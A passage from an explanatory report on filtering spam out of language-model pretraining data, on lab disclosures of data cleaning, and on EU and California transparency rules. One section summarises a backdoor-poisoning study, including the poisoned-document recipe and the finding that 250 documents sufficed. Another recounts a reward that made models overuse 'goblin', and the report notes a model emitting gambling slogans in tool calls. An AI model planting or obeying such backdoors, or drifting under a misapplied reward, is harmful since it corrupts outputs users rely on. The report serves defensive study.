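The results for unfiltered text come from measuring how well a model predicts ordinary English and from a few standard benchmarks. GPT-4o's polluted Chinese tokens would barely affect either, so a model could score very well on both and still put a lottery slogan into a tool call.

Mohri and colleagues looked briefly at false statements. They searched Common Crawl for documents relevant to exam questions on four subjects and had GPT-5 mini judge them. Documents that supported the correct answer outnumbered those that contradicted it by at least 12 to 1. They treat a large model's answer as a weighted vote among similar training passages. If 90 of 100 passages are right, a filter that keeps 45 right passages and 1 wrong one raises the correct share to 98 percent, while a filter that keeps 4 right passages and 1 wrong one lowers it to 80 percent.

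Unfiltered text works relatively well for teaching a model exam subjects. It works worse for a phrase like 大发快三, because most pages that mention it are probably spam and a model would learn its meaning poorly from them. Removing the spam would leave few pages, but a larger share of them would explain that 大发快三 is a lottery game.

Filtering can also affect safety in ways that may not appear in the average loss. In the Twitter experiment, the risk score on harmful requests rose from 68 to 89 when the posts were all junk. Tice and colleagues found that filtering out discussion of AI reduced misaligned choices in their tests. However, Mohri and colleagues cite an argument that some toxic text in pretraining makes toxic behaviour easier to remove later.

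*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) examines how many documents an attacker would need to plant in the training data to poison a model. The team came mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of normal text, followed by a trigger phrase and 400 to 900 random tokens. The team drew these tokens from GPT-4o's vocabulary, so a typical document would include two or three of its polluted Chinese tokens. A successfully poisoned model writes normally until it reads the trigger, then produces gibberish.

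The attack worked on every model from 600 million to 13 billion parameters with 250 poisoned documents, but failed with 100. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the attack still worked when the poison was only 0.00016 percent of its training tokens. The success of this attack therefore depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training data. A filter that catches 99 percent of 25,000 poisoned documents still leaves 250, which was enough in these experiments.

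Ordinary spam is not designed to plant a backdoor, and the random strings that Mohri and colleagues added contained no trigger for a model to learn. Still, spammers can post as many texts as a backdoor needs without targeting a model. The advertisers that Wu and colleagues studied averaged about 250 texts for each contact. When GPT models respond to one slogan with another, this also looks a little like a backdoor, because a rare string triggers text unrelated to the request. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors survive realistic fine-tuning for safety, and further training on clean text gradually weakened a similar backdoor.

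### Machine-written web text

Mohri and colleagues' data dates from before 2023, so it contains little AI-written text, and they say it is unclear whether a larger share would do harm. The usual worry is model collapse, in which models trained on other models' output gradually lose the rarer words, facts and styles of human writing.

Machine-written text is not always harmful. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) treats paraphrases of existing documents as a way to reach a lower loss when fresh text is scarce. But a developer can choose which documents to paraphrase, whereas nobody controls the quality of machine-written pages on the open web, so we can infer little about those pages from experiments with selected paraphrases. For now, it seems sensible to filter them for the same faults as any other page, rather than remove them because a machine wrote them.

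### Choosing how strict to be

A developer can start by working out how often the model will reread the text:

```
passes = training tokens ÷ (available tokens × share kept)
```

Take a developer with 500 billion tokens of Chinese text and enough computing time to train on 1 trillion:

| Filter | Text left | Passes |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the best tenth | 50 billion | 20 |
| Keeps the better half | 250 billion | 4 |
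| Removes only spam, at 2% | 490 billion | 2.04 |
| None | 500 billion | 2 |

Aynetdinov and colleagues summarise earlier work, which found that returns start to diminish after about four passes over the same text, though up to ten passes over a strictly filtered set can still give better results than one pass over a set ten times larger. Twenty passes are probably too many, so this developer should keep closer to half the text than a tenth. If the budget were only 50 billion tokens, the best tenth would be enough for a single pass.

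Removing spam barely changes the number of passes over the training data. The arguments against filtering are based on filters that discard between half and 98 percent of the text, so they apply little to one that removes 2 percent. A developer can therefore filter spam thoroughly even when text is scarce, as long as the filter is precise, and adjust only the quality filter to the budget.

A model trained on loosely filtered text can still use a tokenizer built from only the cleanest part of that text, provided the excluded pages don't include whole subjects that the model will need. Aynetdinov and colleagues built one tokenizer from random German pages and another from their strictest selection. On the same unfiltered test pages, the first needed 1.48 tokens per word and the second 1.40.

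The purpose of the model or dataset can override all of these considerations. A company whose customers write Chinese, or whose model operates other software, has more to lose from a stray spam slogan in the model's output than from a benchmark score half a point lower. If the aim is to keep a subject out of the model, filtering is still useful with more computing. Rathi and Radford found that its effect increases with scale, because filtered models improve more slowly on the removed subject as they grow than unfiltered models do. Someone who publishes a dataset can't know its users' computing budgets, so it may be better to remove only clear spam and attach quality scores to the rest.

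Small trial runs can mislead a developer about the best filter setting. They usually make one pass over plentiful text, which favours the strict filter, while the final run may make several passes. Liu and colleagues found that ordinary extrapolation from small models overestimated the performance of large ones when the data repeated. A fairer trial shrinks the dataset along with the model. If the final run will make four passes over its text, the trial should use a sample small enough for four passes too.

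## Judging what AI laboratories disclose about their data cleaning

A developer can test its own filters, but a customer who buys access to the model has to rely on what the laboratory publishes, which is often very little. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a long safety document for the company's flagship model, covers data filtering in one sentence. OpenAI states that it filtered the training data through its own pipeline, partly to reduce personal information. Readers cannot tell from this how much gambling spam the pipeline removed.

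### Six questions for a model's documentation

A reader can put these questions to a system card, a technical report or any other account of a model's training data:

1. Where did the text come from, and which Common Crawl releases did it include?
2. Which filters ran on each language?
3. How much text did each filter remove?
4. How often was each filter wrong, and on what test set?
5. What text did the developer use to build the tokenizer, and had it passed through the same filters?
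6. After training, did anyone look for spam in the vocabulary and in the model's output?

The answer to the third question is easy to misread. Removing a large share of the text seems thorough, but what matters is how much spam is left:

```
spam share after = spam share before × share of spam kept ÷ share of all text kept
```

Suppose 2 percent of a dataset is spam and the filters keep 7 percent of all the text. If they also keep 7 percent of the spam, the filtered dataset is still 2 percent spam, even though they removed 93 percent of the text. If they keep only 0.5 percent of the spam, the filtered dataset is 0.14 percent spam.

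A laboratory could measure and report the share of spam left after cleaning by having someone read a random sample of the cleaned text. If a Chinese speaker reads 3,000 random Chinese pages and finds no spam, the true share in the Chinese text is very probably below 0.1 percent. Publishing that figure would reveal nothing about how the filters work, but no large laboratory appears to publish one.

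The sixth question also needs a specific answer, because safety tests mostly measure whether a model refuses harmful requests, so a lottery slogan in the middle of a tool call would not count as a failure.

### What the documents answer

The table applies the questions to four models. Beam is the first open-weight model from the US company Reflection, which described it in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026). JoyAI-LLM Flash comes from JD.com. Olmo 3 comes from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which publishes its training text and code as well as its models.

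| | GPT-6 Astra | Beam | JoyAI-LLM Flash | Olmo 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web sources | Common Crawl and OpenAI's crawler | Part of Common Crawl, unnamed providers | Common Crawl to October 2025 | Public text |
| Filters by language | Not given | Detailed for English only | One pipeline for English and Chinese | English only |
| Share removed | Not given | Given for English | Not given | Given for each main step |
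| Error rates | Not given | Given for some filters | Not given | Anyone can measure them |
| Tokenizer's text | Not given | Not given | Not given | Unknown, because the vocabulary derives from GPT-4's |
| Checks after training | Safety and alignment tests | Benchmarks and safety tests | Benchmarks | Benchmarks, with public text for tracing faults |

OpenAI gives more detail in its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which EU law requires. The summary puts the training text at more than 10 trillion tokens. It names only one public dataset, Common Crawl, and does not specify which releases OpenAI used. The release matters because the kind of Chinese spam in Common Crawl has changed a great deal since 2021.

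In the summary, OpenAI names one crawler, its own GPTBot, and gives the collection period as roughly March 2013 to May 2026. OpenAI was founded in December 2015, so either someone else collected the earliest pages or the dates refer to when the pages first appeared.

A crawler's name can help readers judge its exposure to spam. Elastic Security Labs described malware that targets search engines' crawlers. It would presumably show the clean page to GPTBot and to ClaudeBot, the crawler that Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) names for Claude Opus 5. If a hacked site showed spam to everyone, both crawlers would receive it too.

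OpenAI states that the public datasets went through quality filtering, deduplication and safety filtering. It says its measures against illegal content "may include" keyword rules and classifiers, so a reader cannot tell whether OpenAI ran a keyword filter on this model's data.

Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, two configurations of the same model from June 2026, mentions several cleaning methods and names two of them, deduplication and classification. "Classification" could refer to a language detector, a quality filter or a safety filter.

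Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* criticises the GPT-5 and Gemini 3 model cards for describing the models' training data in a few lines, far less than the EU requires. Google has since published an EU training-data summary for Gemini 3 Pro.

*JoyAI-LLM Flash* describes its methods more specifically than these documents do. JD.com first filtered out embedded advertisements line by line. A model then rated each training document on measures including accuracy, "web noise" and safety, and JD.com kept only those rated high quality. But JD.com doesn't state how much text either step removed.

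With Olmo 3, nobody has to take the developer's word for it. If the model produced a gambling slogan, anyone could search the training text for the pages behind it. Even here there is a gap, because Ai2 derived the vocabulary from GPT-4's and OpenAI has not published the text behind that. (GPT-4's vocabulary at least has no polluted Chinese tokens.)

### Beam's figures for English and other languages

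Reflection started with 245 billion raw web pages, and removing exact copies left 97 billion documents. It then separated mathematics, code and science from the rest and cleaned each group with its own rules. For general English text, the report gives the volume after every later step:

| Step | English tokens left | Removed in this step |
|---|---|---|
| Before these steps | 100.8 trillion | |
| Near-copies | 47.0 trillion | 53.4% |
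| Rules | 14.9 trillion | 68.3% |
| Quality classifier | 6.7 trillion | 55.0% |

These steps kept 6.6 percent of the English text. Reflection divided the text that passed the rules into 20 equal tiers by quality score and kept the top nine. Dropping the other 11 accounts for the 55 percent in the last row.

The report also explains how Reflection chose its rules. A language model rated a sample of several thousand documents in each group from 0 to 4, and Reflection compared possible rules with this formula:

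```
efficiency = (average rating of kept text − average rating before) ÷ share of text removed
```

Removing text at random has an efficiency of about zero. Suppose the average rating is 2, and a rule removes the 2 percent of the text that is spam, all of it rated 0. The average rises by 0.04, to 2 ÷ 0.98 = 2.04. Dividing that rise by the share of text removed, 0.02, gives an efficiency of about 2. This is the highest score a rule can get here, even though the average hardly changes, so a rule doesn't score lower for targeting something rare. But a sample of a few thousand documents would contain only a handful of examples of any one kind of spam, so the search might never find the rule.

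Reflection compared its quality classifier with those of DCLM and FineWeb-Edu using AUC, the chance that a classifier scores a randomly chosen good page above a randomly chosen bad one. Random scoring would give an AUC of 0.5.

| Test | DCLM | FineWeb-Edu | Reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web pages | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.95 |
| Small set of difficult pages | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.91 |

The score in the first row makes Reflection's classifier look better than it is. A language model labeled the ordinary pages, and Reflection trained its classifier on labels from the same source, so the score partly measures how well the classifier reproduces that model's labels. The second row is better evidence because people chose the pages and the labels were clear-cut. Both rows report AUC, which measures how well a classifier ranks pages, so neither gives an error rate, such as the share of bad pages that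 pass at the chosen cutoff.

The report does give proper error rates for two filters on scanned documents. One detects pages where the text-recognition model got stuck repeating itself. Its precision is 89.5 percent and its recall is 92.0 percent, and it wrongly flags 0.06 percent of clean pages. These figures imply that roughly one page in 180 has the fault, a rarity that makes recall as hard to measure as it is for spam.

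Reflection solved this by checking more of the pages that were likely to be faulty, then weighting each page by how many it stood for. Take an invented collection of a million pages, in which an automatic check marks 10,000 as risky:

| | Risky pages | Other pages |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 10,000 | 990,000 |
| Pages read | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Pages that each one stands for | 10 | 990 |
| Faulty pages found | 500 | 1 |
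| Faulty pages the filter caught | 480 | 0 |

```
unweighted recall = 480 ÷ 501 = 96%
weighted recall   = (480 × 10) ÷ (500 × 10 + 1 × 990) = 80%
```

The unweighted figure is too high because the sample contains so few ordinary pages. The weighted figure is a fair estimate but uncertain, since a single missed page among the ordinary ones lowers it by 16 points. A developer could measure a spam filter's recall the same way, and ought to publish the number of faulty pages with the result.

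The report, however, contains very little about Chinese spam. Non-English web text makes up 5 percent of Beam's training tokens, or about 1.2 trillion. Reflection says this text went through a similar process, with filters adapted to each language, but gives no volumes or error rates for it. Beam's documentation is therefore not much more informative for a Chinese speaker than OpenAI's.

An appendix describes a keyword filter that counted the blocked words and phrases on each page, using a list for the page's detected language. The report doesn't give the contents of the lists or how many matches it took to remove a page. The filter would probably miss Chinese slogans under an English article, because it would check the page against the English list only.

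The report gives the tokenizer's vocabulary size as 151,936. Several of Alibaba's Qwen3 models have the same size in their published configuration files, so Reflection may have reused Qwen's vocabulary. If so, Beam has the 48 tokens that Zhang and colleagues' detector flagged in Qwen's. This inference rests on a single number, but anyone with the model's files can check it.

Reflection has a good way to trace faults that customers report. It fixed the order of the pretraining text before training began and recorded which document every token came from. If Beam produced a slogan, Reflection could find the pages that contained it. In a later training stage, its engineers inspected the text behind sudden jumps in training loss and built filters for the corrupted or repetitive material they found. Repeated slogans soon become predictable, though, so a page of spam made up of them would not cause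 such a jump.

### Filters for weapons knowledge

Laboratories have disclosed somewhat more about their filters for dangerous knowledge. OpenAI states in its gpt-oss model card that it filtered the pretraining data for harmful content, especially hazardous knowledge about biology, by reusing GPT-4o's pretraining filters for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material. In 2025, Anthropic published work on filtering such material out of pretraining data.

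OpenAI's statement also indicates that the company was already filtering certain subjects out of the pretraining text for GPT-4o, the model whose vocabulary contains many gambling slogans. It doesn't establish that OpenAI had a filter for gambling or pornography, or that the text used to train the tokenizer passed through any of these filters.

Outsiders have had to infer, partly from gpt-oss's embeddings, whether the spam stayed in the pretraining text. OpenAI does not appear to have confirmed or denied that it did.

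Reusing an old filter makes more sense for weapons content than for spam, because nuclear physics terms change much more slowly than gambling slogans.

### OpenAI's goblin filter

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (April 29, 2026) gives an unusually full account of a cleaning problem, although the unwanted text came from the company's own models and not from the web. It explains why the models kept using goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors.

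OpenAI first noticed the habit in November 2025, after it released GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was too familiar in conversation, so the company began to look for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked to include both words in the search. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 percent since the release and use of "gremlin" by 52 percent, which did not seem alarming at the time.

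With GPT-5.4 the habit became much more noticeable, and a second investigation found where it was concentrated. ChatGPT users could choose a personality for the model, and one of the options was "Nerdy". It produced 2.5 percent of all responses but 66.7 percent of the mentions of "goblin". Per response, that is about 78 times the rate for everyone else:

```
(66.7 ÷ 2.5) ÷ (33.3 ÷ 97.5) = 78
```

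Part of the difference came from the personality's instructions to use playful language. The rest came from reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which the model writes answers and a scoring system rewards the better ones. OpenAI used Codex to compare answers to the same task with and without the creature words. The reward for the Nerdy personality favoured the answers with those words in 76.2 percent of the datasets.

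OpenAI had applied that reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but the habit spread. Mentions of goblins and gremlins increased by nearly the same proportion in answers written without the instructions as in answers written with them. The reward made creature words more common in the answers, and OpenAI reuses some of its models' answers as examples for fine-tuning, so the next round of training strengthened the habit. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin".

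In March 2026 OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality. It also removed the reward that favoured the creatures and filtered training data containing creature words. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so it used the words even more than GPT-5.4, although it never had the Nerdy option. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex's prompt to suppress the goblins, and published a command for users who wanted them back.

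The account shows how OpenAI expanded a keyword list that began with two words. Its researchers found that "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" were also tics, but that most uses of "frog" were legitimate, so a filter that removed every example containing "frog" would have deleted mostly good text.

OpenAI doesn't report how many examples the filter removed, whether "frog" was on the final list, or how often the other words were used legitimately, as "troll" would be in a question about Norse folklore. Deleting such a question from fine-tuning data probably does little harm, because a developer can replace it, but applying the same rule to web text would remove a lot of fiction and mythology.

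The filter also could not have solved the problem alone, because the model would have learned to mention creatures again as long as the reward favoured them. Web spam is different, since nothing in a developer's own training rewards a lottery slogan. More generally, Cloud and colleagues found in 2025 that a model can pick up a trait from another model's writing even when no word in the text hints at it.

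The overuse of words like "goblin" may also have reached a later model by another route, synthetic training data. OpenAI's EU summary lists GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 among the models that wrote such data for GPT-6 Astra. Two of these three models overused creature words, and GPT-5.4 also put gambling slogans in a customer's tool calls. OpenAI may well have filtered the creature words and slogans out of the synthetic data, but the summary doesn't mention any such filtering.

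Users and employees noticed the goblins, which no benchmark score or training statistic had shown. OpenAI then counted words in the model's output and compared the count with an earlier model's. The same method would also work for gambling slogans, and would be easier because each polluted token has a fixed number. OpenAI could search its models' tool calls for a few hundred of these numbers and publish how often they appear in each release.

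### What the EU requires

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models, including large language models, to publish a summary of each model's training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the format for the summary. The duty has applied to new models since August 2, 2025, and the Commission's AI Office has enforced it since August 2, 2026. Models already on the market before August 2, 2025, have until August 2, 2027, so a summary for GPT-4o is not due yet. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

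The main purpose is to help people enforce their rights, especially copyright. The notice explicitly protects "the precise manner in which providers curate the data" as confidential. The form therefore asks for little that bears on spam:

- **Size.** The provider chooses one of three ranges for text, and the middle one runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. The figure describes the data after filtering, so a reader cannot calculate how much the filters removed.
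- **Languages.** The provider describes the languages in the data, with particular attention to the EU's official ones. Chinese and Korean are not among them.
- **Public datasets.** The provider names the large ones. If it used only part of a dataset, it must describe its general approach to choosing that part.
- **Crawled sites.** The provider lists the top 10 percent of domain names by the amount of text it took from each. Smaller companies may list fewer.
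- **Illegal content.** The provider describes in general terms how it removed illegal material, for example with keywords or classifiers. The form excludes "data selection practices", such as those meant to make the model more capable.

The question about parts of datasets comes closest to covering filters. Nearly every developer filters Common Crawl, so the answer should describe how. In its answer for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI states only that the training data includes text from Common Crawl.

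A full list of domains would be of limited help in spotting spam, because hacked government and university sites would appear on it under trustworthy names. Instead of a list, OpenAI's summary gives categories such as academic repositories, government resources and "region-specific portals".

The question about illegal content probably doesn't cover most gambling and pornography advertising. The notice mentions child sexual abuse material, terrorist content and copyright infringement as examples. Casino advertising may be legal in one EU country and illegal in another. A Chinese lottery slogan on a hacked site is mainly a quality problem.

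### How well laboratories have complied

In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (January 2026), Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz reported finding no summaries from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They found four from smaller developers and a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4. When asked whether it had used public data, Microsoft answered that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

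Most large laboratories have published summaries since then. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) describes the situation on August 7, just after enforcement began. The lab, at Trinity College Dublin, found that no provider had listed the websites it crawled, and that most named Common Crawl without specifying a version. MiniMax was the only Chinese provider with a summary.

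AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a tracker that the lab has updated since, counts 80 summaries and 46 models that appear to need one but lack it. The missing ones include gpt-oss, which OpenAI released three days after the duty began. The tracker grades summaries from A+ to F:

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
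| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
| Muse Spark | Meta | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | D+ | D+ |

The tracker lists no summary for Alibaba's Qwen models or Moonshot's Kimi models. Both companies train on a lot of Chinese text, so this gap matters particularly to anyone concerned about Chinese spam.

These grades measure how well a provider filled in the form, not how well it cleaned its data. In Blankvoort and colleagues' method, an evaluator scores up to 242 items in eight sections and averages the scores by section. Only one section concerns data processing, and it covers copyright opt-outs as well as illegal content. Apertus could have earned its A even if its dataset were full of lottery spam, and DeepSeek's D+ doesn't show that its dataset is dirty. The earlier vocabulary that DeepSeek used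 for V3 and R1 was among the cleanest that Zhang and colleagues examined.

### Whether the laws would reveal a cleaning failure

If OpenAI had completed the EU form for GPT-4o in May 2024, it could truthfully have written that the text was multilingual, came partly from Common Crawl and had passed through filters for quality and safety. Those answers would not have revealed the gambling slogans. The AI Office would not have found them either, because its role is to check whether the summary is adequate, not whether the training data includes specific content.

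California's AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level description of their training datasets, including whether they cleaned, processed or modified the data and for what purpose. But a developer can say that it filtered the data to improve quality and safety. The law doesn't require it to report how much it removed, how often the filters were wrong or what text it used for the tokenizer.

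Another part of the EU's AI Act requires further disclosure, but not to the public. A provider must keep technical documentation that covers its curation methods, including cleaning and filtering, and give it to the AI Office on request. It must also give information about those methods to companies that build the model into their own products. These companies therefore have some legal basis for asking how the provider filtered Chinese text and what text it used to train the tokenizer, although the provider may still withhold trade secrets.

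Neither law requires a developer to publish a model's vocabulary. OpenAI chose to publish GPT-4o's vocabulary, so users were able to find the spam in it within a day of the model's release.
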